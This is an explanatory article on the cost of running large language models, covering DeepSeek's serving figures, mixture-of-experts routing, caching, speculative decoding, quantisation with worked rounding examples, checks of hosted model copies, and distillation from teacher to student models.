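Even that is much more than DeepSeek earned, because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and prices were lower at night. DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was substantially lower but gave no figure. Collecting 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the cost of its chips.

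The cost is also on the low side because DeepSeek counted only the servers in use and moved the others to research and training at night. A company with no other work for its chips would have had to pay for the peak of 278 servers all day, which comes to $106,752, or 23% more.

The service was also slow, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, and the conversations were short. The average output token had 4,989 tokens of stored context, compared with 86,200 for OpenRouter's average agentic request. Serving long agent sessions at higher speeds would probably cost more per output token for the same model.

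### Mixture of experts

Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. Its layers contain 256 blocks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to 8 of them. In Erdil's model, V3 costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters, costs $1.31 at 61 tokens per second.

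The drawback is that different users' tokens go to different experts, so a server with many users has to read nearly all the weights anyway, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. If routing is random, the expected share of the experts that a batch of b tokens needs is

1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

which is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100. With 100 users, the chips read almost all the experts' weights, yet each expert handles only about three tokens. A mixture-of-experts model needs a far bigger batch than an ordinary one before the reading cost per user becomes small.

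DeepSeek solves this by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling requests from a very large number of users. A writing unit has 144 chips with two experts on each, and a reading unit has 32 chips with nine on each. Together, one unit of each kind costs about $8,400 a day at $2 per chip-hour, whether or not there are enough customers to fill them.

### Keeping and shrinking the stored context

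In DeepSeek's one-day sample, 56.3% of input tokens came from an on-disk cache. At 14 cents per million, processing those tokens from scratch would have added about $47,000 to the day's cost, so caching cut the total by roughly a third. Agents can gain much more from caching. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its benchmarks, the median request has 140,000 input tokens, and a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of them. In practice, the provider has to store the cached data until the customer's next request. Chip memory is the fastest but holds the least, so operators move older data to the server's ordinary memory and then to disk.

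Caching saves the work of processing the prompt again, but the chip must still fetch the stored context for every token it writes. Mistral Large 2, a 2024 open-weight model, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip must read 36 gigabytes for each output token, and Erdil calculates that this alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Estimates of the world's computing capacity therefore vary widely with the length of requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the chips in existence at the end of 2025 could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6.

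Newer models store less context data per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored context to about 60 kilobytes per token and lowers the reading cost in the same example to about $1. But the model does about four times as much arithmetic when it relates a new token to the earlier ones, so arithmetic can become the limiting factor on contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, even while the model is generating output.

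That trade-off suited models that mostly generate text, but not agents, which mostly process input. According to SemiAnalysis, this is why most leading open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4, have dropped the technique. They combine sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens, with an older method of compressing the stored context.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, goes further by using linear attention in most of its layers. Linear attention compresses everything the model has read into a fixed-size block of numbers, so these layers need the same amount of computation per token however long the text is. It tends to be worse at recalling details from far back, so Moonshot kept full attention in some layers. Kimi Linear, the earlier model Moonshot used to test the design, had full attention in one layer in four.

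Linear attention also complicates caching. An ordinary cache can be cut at any point, so a new request can reuse the part it shares with an old one. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead, and a summary of 100,000 tokens can't be reused for a request that shares only the first 60,000. Servers therefore save snapshots along the way. The open-source program vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so memory use still grows with length.

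### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up token generation. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. The server accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from a corrected distribution. This procedure guarantees that the final text has the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

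If each guess has probability α of being accepted, a draft of γ tokens yields on average

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

tokens per pass. Erdil estimated α at 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, a four-token draft yields about three tokens for each pass of the large model. After counting the time spent on drafting, Erdil's model puts the gain at 66% more speed for Llama 3 70B and a doubling for Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token. An operator can take the gain as speed or use it to serve more people on the same chips.

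Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it for drafts that the server throws away. This hardly matters when memory is the limit, but the technique helps less when the chip is already busy with arithmetic. Some newer models don't need a separate drafting model because their developers add small prediction components to the main one. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes this version, called multi-token prediction, as a standard method for serving large models.

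### Separate machines for reading and writing

Reading a prompt needs fast arithmetic and writing the answer needs fast memory, so a chip that does both is always badly matched to one of them. A long prompt can also delay other users' answers on the same chip. Many operators now read prompts on one group of machines and send the stored context over the network to another group, which writes the answers. They can then choose the batch size and number of chips for each job separately, as DeepSeek did with its 32-chip and 144-chip units.

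Using separate machines to read prompts and generate tokens adds network traffic, about 6 gigabytes for a 100,000-token context on DeepSeek-V3. The operator also has to divide the machines correctly between the two jobs. Longer prompts require more machines for reading, while better caching reduces the number needed. If the ratio is wrong, one group sits idle while requests queue for the other.

Operators usually introduce separation together with other changes, so its own savings are hard to isolate. The best public test combined it with spreading experts over many chips. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100 chips. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, each server read 52,300 tokens or wrote 22,300 tokens per second. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per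 million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That figure matches a rent of $2 per chip-hour for the writing machines alone, so the full cost would be higher.

### Who gets the savings

LMSYS published that result on 5 May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek described its system, and believed it was the first open-source version to come close to DeepSeek's speed at large scale. The gap has since closed further. When DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced launch-day software for it, including support for its new attention design. By the second half of 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* listed a setup for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with separate machines for reading and writing and six-token drafts, along with the exact launch command, so a hosting company can copy it.

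Software can matter as much as hardware in the first weeks after a model's release. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers made V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of its release. They started from software that barely worked, so the speedup is better evidence of how bad launch-day performance can be than of how much a mature system can improve.

Published methods do not remove the advantages of size. A large provider can fill a 144-chip unit at all hours, and it has training jobs to run on idle chips at night. Newer hardware can widen the cost differences between providers. At 125 tokens per second for each user on R1, SemiAnalysis measured up to 4.4 times more output per chip from a rack linking 72 chips than from eight-chip servers with the same generation of chip, because the rack can spread the experts more widely. The ranking can reverse at other speeds and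 on other models. At 200 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* put the same kind of rack at $5.92 per million tokens and a newer eight-chip server at $1.41. A provider that buys the wrong machine for its customers can pay about four times as much per token as a rival.

None of these advantages is exclusive to proprietary companies. DeepSeek is large and publishes its weights, and a big cloud company can host open-weight models on the same racks that it rents to OpenAI. Others can also offer very fast service, for which OpenAI has been evaluating specialised chips. In a SemiAnalysis test, the open-source program TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight ordinary Nvidia chips, though only for one user at a time. Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, already use TileRT for their fast services.

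Secret techniques are a more promising advantage. On 30 June 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that OpenAI had found optimisations that cut the cost of running its existing models by more than half, citing one person who knew of discussions among the company's engineers. It also reported that OpenAI had tried the techniques on ChatGPT for visitors without an account, and that at one point a couple of hundred Nvidia chips were enough to serve them all. According to Long Yue's *OpenAI压缩推理成本50%*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, The Information's reporter said OpenAI was keeping the method even from other employees because rival laboratories would quickly adopt it if it leaked.

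The evidence for the saving is thin. Visitors without accounts can use very few of ChatGPT's features, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that the saving may not carry over to the full product. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips the service needed before. The Information guessed that OpenAI used quantisation, better caching, batching and routing of easy queries to cheaper models, all of which hosting companies already use. If so, OpenAI may partly have been catching up with those companies.

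Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, halving the cost would equal about four or five months of the general decline, if the saving is real and new and applies to everything OpenAI sells. OpenAI could use that time to earn a higher margin or undercut its rivals, until they find the same method or a better one.

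## How quantisation makes models cheaper to run

A chip generating text with a language model spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has less to fetch. Developers long stored each weight in 16 bits, usually in a format called BF16. Moonshot and OpenAI have released open-weight models that use 4 bits for most weights, and anyone who downloads a model can compress it further.

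### Rounding four numbers by hand

Four bits can represent 16 different values, and eight bits can represent 256. The simplest way to quantise is to take a small group of weights, space the available levels evenly between the smallest and the largest, and move each weight to the nearest level. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the rule in a form equivalent to this:

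level = round((x − min) ÷ s), where s = (max − min) ÷ (2^b − 1)

Here x is the weight, b is the number of bits, and s is the scale, or the gap between neighbouring levels. The computer stores a level for each weight, plus one scale and one minimum for the whole group. To use a weight, it computes min + s × level.

Take the weights 0.12, −0.30, 0.45 and 0.07. They span 0.75, and 4 bits give 15 steps, so s is 0.05.

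| Weight | (x − min) ÷ s | Stored level | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 7.4 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The error is at most half a step, or 0.025 here. With 8 bits, the steps would be about 0.003 wide and the largest error about 0.0015.

Outliers cause the largest rounding errors. If the third weight were 4.5 instead of 0.45, the step would grow to 0.32, and both 0.12 and 0.07 would come back as 0.02, losing the difference between them. Practical formats therefore divide weights into small groups, each with its own scale. In MXFP4, a 4-bit industry standard, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes up 4.25 bits in total. Its levels are unevenly spaced, at 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times the scale, which gives more precision near zero, where most weights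 lie.

The chip multiplies the weights by activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer and change with the text. Activations are harder to round, because a few of them can be up to 100 times larger than average. Many formats therefore compress the weights to 4 bits and keep the activations at 8 or 16.

### What smaller numbers save

A model's weights take up as many bytes as it has parameters, times the number of bits, divided by eight.

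| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |

Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks real models by a little less than half, because developers leave the most sensitive parts at higher precision. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), A.X K2, a large model from the Korean company SK Telecom, needs 646 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits and 370 at 4, a saving of 43%.

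Smaller weights also raise the maximum speed at which a chip can generate text for one user, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for each token. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, uses 42 billion of its parameters per token. Apple's M5 Ultra chip can read 1,200 gigabytes a second. At 8 bits per parameter, the chip has to read 42 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most about 29 tokens a second. At 4 bits it reads 21 gigabytes, and the maximum rises to about 57.

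Measured gains are smaller than that. Kurtić and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on an Nvidia A6000 chip, one request at a time, with 256 tokens of input and 1,024 of output per request. A request took 24.5 seconds at 16 bits, 15.9 at 8 bits and 9.7 at 4 bits. Cutting the bits to a quarter made the model 2.5 times as fast rather than four times, because reading weights is only part of the work.

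A busy server gains less from 4-bit weights because arithmetic is the bottleneck in large batches, and 4-bit weights don't speed up the arithmetic when activations stay at 16 bits. Compressing both weights and activations to 8 bits does speed it up. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H100 chips under heavy load, the 8-bit version handled 1.77 times as many requests as the original, and the 4-bit version handled 1.55 times as many.

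The largest savings came from needing fewer chips. Kurtić and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and on four at 4-bit precision. With one request at a time, the 4-bit version cost about a fifth as much per request, because it used a quarter of the chips and they spent less time exchanging data. When serving many requests at once on 16 chips, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions each handled about three times as many as the 16-bit version.

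### Compressing a finished model

The oldest approach quantises a model after it has been trained. GPTQ, published in 2022, runs sample text through the model to measure how much each weight affects the results. It then rounds the weights in turn, adjusting those not yet rounded to offset the error. AWQ, a later method, also uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest activations, and rescales them to reduce the rounding error.

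Earlier studies had favoured AWQ over GPTQ or found a tie. Kurtić and colleagues found almost no difference on academic tests, with AWQ ahead by 0.23 and 0.35 points out of 100 on two sizes of Llama. On open-ended chat and coding tasks, GPTQ led by 2.9 and 0.8 points. They attribute GPTQ's results to better sample text and a better rule for cutting off extreme values, which suggests that careful tuning matters about as much as the choice of method.

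Later methods deal with outliers by rotation, multiplying a block of numbers by a matrix that spreads each large value across the whole block so that no single number dominates the scale. The rotation is reversible, so the calculation gives the same answer apart from rounding. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) studies how several such techniques for models that are already trained work in combination.

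### Training with the rounding in place

A developer can also round the weights during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes this procedure for a new model of the same name. On each training step, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits, converts them back and runs the model on the result. It then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the output does not change and there is no sign of which direction would reduce the error. The software therefore ignores the rounding in this calculation.

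Moonshot used this approach for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model that it released in November 2025 with 4-bit weights. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), heavy compression can make reasoning models less accurate because they work through a problem in many passes. To limit this loss, Moonshot trained the mixture-of-experts parts of the model with rounding during the last phase of training. The model description on Nvidia's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* page calls the resulting savings lossless, but this is the seller's own claim.

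Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, the company trained the model with rounding from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, when a model first learns from worked examples after training on bulk text. K3 uses MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. An inventory on Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* page lists 249,694 blocks of weights. Of these, 247,296 are in 4 bits, and all of those belong to the experts. The attention layers and other small components stay at higher precision. Rounding only the experts makes sense because they hold most of the parameters and account for most of the data read from memory.

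Rounding during training also saves the developer money. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a huge number of its own attempts, and generating them is the largest cost for InfiX-V1. The developers therefore generate the attempts with 4-bit weights, and also round the weights in the training software so that the two copies of the model behave alike.

A more ambitious goal is to do all of training, including the long first phase on bulk text, at low precision. DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* why using 4 bits is harder. The training software keeps a precise master copy of every weight and adjusts it slightly at each step. If a weight sits near the midpoint between two 4-bit values, tiny adjustments make its rounded version jump back and forth, and the model never settles.

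Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD trained a 20-billion-parameter model from scratch to test a remedy. Every 200 steps, they compared how far each rounded weight and its master copy had moved. If the rounded weight had moved more than four times as far, they set the master copy to the rounded weight's value. The final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, was 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 for 16-bit training and 3.3418 for 4-bit training without the remedy. The model needed 5% more steps than the 16-bit version to reach a target score, compared with 20% more without the remedy.

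That 5% is rough, because Wang and colleagues checked the score only every 768 steps and the difference amounts to about one check. They also emulated the 4-bit arithmetic on ordinary hardware, so they did not measure any gain in speed. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) covers models of up to 30 billion parameters but also relies on emulation.

### Compressing the stored context

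A provider can also round the stored context. For Mistral Large 2 with a 100,000-token context, storing it at 8 bits instead of 16 would cut the context data a chip has to read for each output token from 36 gigabytes to 18. Kurtić and colleagues did not test this and listed its effect on accuracy as an open question.

K3 has less to round because most of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size block of numbers however long the text is. The blogger codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that this block is a 128 by 128 matrix. K3 has 69 such layers with 96 attention heads each, so if every head keeps one matrix, they hold about 109 million numbers, or 0.2 gigabytes at 16 bits. The remaining 24 layers still keep a record that grows with the text, and a provider could round that.

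### How much quality is lost

Kurtić and colleagues, most of whom work at Red Hat, have published the fullest public measurements. They ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama 3.1, comparing the 16-bit originals with versions in 8-bit floating point, 8-bit integers, and 4-bit integers for the weights alone. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning, chat, coding and long documents. They then repeated part of the comparison on reasoning models that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into smaller Llama and Qwen models, averaging 20 answers per question because scores vary widely from run to run.

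The table gives the share of the original model's average score that each version kept.

| Model | Tests | 8-bit float | 8-bit integer | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Hard academic | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hard academic | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hard academic | 101.2% | 101.5% | 96.1% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | Maths and science | 100.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
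| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Maths and science | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | Maths and science | 100.6% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Maths and science | 100.3% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Rounding can't systematically improve a model, so the figures above 100% are noise, and differences of a point or so mean little. Eight-bit floating point has essentially no effect on scores. Four-bit weights lower scores by one to three percent for most models, and by more for the smallest. On a hard mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.1% to 24.6%, though the uncertainty on each score is more than five points.

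Quantised models held up fairly well on long documents. On a test with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1 against 82.8 for the original, and the 70B model scored 82.2 against 83.3. That range includes the length of OpenRouter's average agentic request. Kurtić and colleagues did not test the 405B model on long documents because it was too expensive.

A compressed model can match the original's scores and still word its answers differently. When asked the same questions with randomness switched off, the compressed 70B and 405B models gave answers that shared only about 70% of their words with the originals' by one standard measure, although the meaning was nearly always the same.

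How much accuracy a model loses to quantisation depends a lot on who does the compressing. An earlier study found that Llama 3.1 405B lost ten points on a set of academic tests when run with 8-bit integers. Kurtić and colleagues cut that loss to 0.7 points with better tuning, so a hosting company with the same weights and a careless setup could easily deliver a noticeably worse model.

The newer A.X K2 report also found a small average loss. It compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions on eleven tasks in English and Korean, and the average score fell only from 78.95 to 78.19. The losses were concentrated in mathematics, where scores fell by 2.5 points on grade-school word problems and 2.4 on competition problems. The score on a coding test rose by 1.2 points, but that is only two questions out of 164, too few to be meaningful. The drop on word problems is 33 questions out of 1,319, which is harder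 to attribute to chance. It is also consistent with the idea that rounding does more harm when an answer depends on a chain of correct steps.

### Where it breaks

Agents work through the longest chains of steps. If compression added a 0.1% chance per turn of an error that ruins the job, about 11% of jobs would fail over 112 turns, the average length of an agentic conversation on OpenRouter. With a 0.5% chance per turn, 43% would. Agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller, but a loss too small to show up on a test of single questions could still matter to someone running an agent overnight. There is much less direct evidence on how compression affects agents than on how it affects question-answering.

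Below 4 bits the error grows quickly, because removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between levels. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* page, from a group of volunteers who compressed K3 further, gives an error measure of 0.043 at 4 bits, 0.181 at 3 and 0.451 at 2. At 2 bits, 12% of the weights fell outside the range that the format could represent. These figures describe the weights and don't translate directly into test scores. The extra compression does let K3 fit on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The model needs 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which is more than that server can hold, but 875 gigabytes at an average of 2.5 bits.

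*Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantised models in public registries that don't work, a fault that users may discover only after downloading many gigabytes.

### One name, several versions

Two hosting companies can sell customers different versions of a model under the same name. The Hugging Face conversion of K3, for example, replaces Moonshot's format with 4-bit integers in groups of 128 weights instead of 32, to suit the serving program SGLang. Both versions could be described as "4-bit K3", but they will not give identical answers.

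Moonshot AI began testing hosts after users complained about K2. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent each host 4,000 requests that might require the model to call a tool, such as a search engine, and measured the share of the resulting calls that followed the required format. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service and Fireworks scored 100% with K2 Thinking, while Google's cloud service scored 86%, Together 85% and Chutes 83%. With an older version of K2, four hosts scored between 72% and 73%.

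Most of the evidence points to software rather than compression as the cause of the hosts' errors. Moonshot did not record what precision each host used, but K2 Thinking already came in 4 bits, so hosts had little reason to shrink it further. The four hosts at about 72% scored almost the same as the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang, at 76% and 73%, which suggests that they were running similar software with similar faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failures on K2's tool calls to the templates that turn a conversation into text for the model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with K2.6, Moonshot attributed a significant part of the odd benchmark results to users choosing the wrong settings, though it also found widespread differences between hosts.

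Moonshot also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the hosts it grades and one of its two scores measures how closely a host's behaviour matches that of Moonshot's own API. Still, the spread between hosts is far larger than the one to three percent loss that 4-bit weights usually cause. Willison had already written in August 2025 that even knowing a host's quantisation may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform.

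Customers can check a host's copy of a model in a few ways. Moonshot's newer verifier includes a mathematics exam with very long answers, meant to expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss, but the full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Statistical tests are cheaper, and compare the pattern of word choices in a host's answers with that of a reference copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried three such tests on small models from Meta, Mistral and Google. None reliably caught the 8-bit versions of the Mistral and Google models, but versions that are so hard to tell from the originals are unlikely to be much worse.

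Hosts that secretly substitute 4-bit versions of models are easier to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates that about 82 queries would expose a host that mixed a 4-bit version of a very small model with the 16-bit one, and reports that larger models are easier to check. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes a public score for how closely each host's answers match those of the developer's own service. Hosts that disclose their compression would face no penalty.

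### Who can use it

Quantisation on its own gives open-weight models no cost advantage, because proprietary providers can use it too. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, rounds only the experts, an idea that InfiX-V1's developers adopted. This doesn't prove that OpenAI serves GPT-6 in 4 bits, but a company that has released the technique publicly has little reason not to use it. Developers may even have an advantage over hosts, because they can train with the rounding in place, while a host that receives 16-bit weights has to compress them afterwards and accept the loss of accuracy.

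A hosting company can convert an open-weight model to whatever format suits its chips, and a customer can accept slightly lower quality to run it on a much smaller machine. Only OpenAI can make these choices for GPT-6. The freedom to convert open-weight models also leads to the inconsistency that Moonshot measured. A proprietary provider controls every copy of its model, so it can promise the same behaviour everywhere, but its customers have no reference copy to check that promise against.

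Quantisation matters most to people who want to run a model on their own machines. At 16 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model needs 70 gigabytes of memory, more than any ordinary graphics card has. At 4 bits it needs 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte card, with some room left for the stored context. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B runs at 60 to 100 tokens a second on a second-hand card costing about $2,000. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agents on consumer hardware, would need 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. A copy of its model card on Hugging Face's *Optime-30B* page dates it to August 2026.

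Larger models now run on desktop machines too. Nvidia lists DeepSeek's 284-billion-parameter V4 Flash and a 276-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab among those that run on one of its DGX Station workstations. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes running it on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, where it fixed bugs in a real iPhone app and edited video.

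Meta does not state the precision, but the two machines together hold 1,024 gigabytes, so the 16-bit version would not fit and the 8-bit version would. A 4-bit version would fit on one machine, with about 100 gigabytes free for everything else. If Meta used 8 bits and the machines ran one after the other, each handling half the layers, the maximum speed would be 29 tokens a second.

Real speeds are likely to be lower. When Awni Hannun ran the 4-bit K2 Thinking on two of the previous generation of these machines, it generated about 15 tokens a second, according to InfoQ (2025). OpenRouter's average agentic conversation has roughly 97,000 output tokens. Generating these would take nearly an hour at 29 tokens a second and 1.8 hours at 15, excluding the time to process the prompts. The user also needs a terabyte of memory, as Bell (2026) noted in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*.

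Saving money is usually a weak reason to run a model at home. If the $2,000 card lasts three years and generates 80 tokens a second continuously, the hardware costs about $0.26 per million output tokens, before electricity. If it runs only a tenth of the time, the cost is $2.64. OpenAI charges $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna's output, so the card has to run more than half the time to match it, and a typical individual won't come close to that. The card would compare better if it served several requests at once or mostly processed input, since the owner pays no separate fee for input. A company has better reasons to run its own model if it can't send its data to an outside provider or wants a model nobody can withdraw or change.

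The strongest open-weight models remain out of reach for nearly all such users. Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends systems with 64 or more chips, even with 4-bit weights. Moonshot has already gained most of what quantisation can offer on that model. A model's owner can cut memory fourfold by going from 16 bits to 4, but only once, and each bit removed below 4 reduces accuracy far more than the one before. If the price of a given capability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, most of the fall will have to come from other sources.

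## How distillation passes capability to smaller and open models

Distillation can cut inference costs much more than quantisation, because it moves part of a large model's ability into a model with a fraction of the parameters. A developer trains the small model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Proprietary providers use the technique to make cheaper models. Competitors can also train students on those providers' outputs, and in 2026 American laboratories accused Chinese ones of doing so on a large scale.

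### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noticed that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers contain information. A program that labels photographs may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. Training a student model only on the correct labels leaves this information out.

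Probabilities that small hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues divided the teacher's raw scores, z, by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose the teacher scores BMW, garbage truck and carrot at 10, 5 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.67% and 0.012%. At T = 5 they are 65%, 24% and 11%, so the student can learn from the order of the wrong answers. It trains on a loss with two parts:

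loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + w × H(correct label, student at 1)

The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ gets smaller as the student's probabilities q approach the target probabilities p. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight, w, on the correct label. The first term is multiplied by T² because its influence on training otherwise shrinks roughly as 1/T² when the temperature T rises.

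"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. When every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after its bias against that digit was corrected. In a speech recognition experiment, one distilled network kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten networks, with a tenth of the computation.

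### Learning from text

The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens at every position in a text. This requires the teacher's weights or an API that returns the probabilities. The two models' vocabularies must also match, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes methods for models that split text into tokens differently.

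The simpler approach is to train the student on text generated by the teacher, as if it were the correct answer. Ordinary API access is enough for this. The training data includes the tokens the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were.

A student like this is trained only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. After it makes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, the teacher's original solution no longer helps. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a general 2011 result on imitation, which found that in the worst case, the total harm from small errors grows with the square of the task's length. An answer ten times as long could then suffer a hundred times as much harm.

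On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write while the teacher scores each token. In the most common version, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the loss for each token is

log p − log q

where p is the student's probability for the token it wrote and q is the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the loss is 2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the loss is −0.6 and training makes it more likely. The weakness is that a bad score does not identify a better token, so some versions also supply the teacher's top choices.

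Developers also choose whether to penalise the student for missing anything the teacher might write or for writing what the teacher wouldn't. The choice matters because a small student can't reproduce everything the teacher does. If the teacher has two quite different good answers, a student that must cover both may put too much probability on poor answers in between, while one that must only avoid bad answers tends to settle on one of the good ones.

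| Method | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | Weights, or an API that returns probabilities |
| Copying text | Written answers, and the reasoning if the provider shows it | Ordinary API |
| Student writes, teacher scores tokens | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Weights, or an API that scores submitted text |
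| Student writes, teacher marks the answer | One mark for the whole answer, used as a reward in reinforcement learning | Ordinary API |

A provider that distils its own model can use any of these methods. Outsiders usually have access only to a proprietary model's text output, but they can use every method on an open-weight model.

### What written reasoning changed

Early attempts to imitate proprietary models gave disappointing results. According to Song and Zheng, a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues found that a student model can closely copy its teacher's style and still lack its competence. A short, finished answer contains little of the work that produced it.

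Reasoning models write that work out. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected 800,000 samples from R1 and used them to train smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these scores:

| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
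| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |

The smallest student solves most of the ordinary mathematics problems in MATH-500, but on the science questions in GPQA Diamond it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Size seems to matter less for applying a practised method than for recalling facts, which a small model has less room to store.

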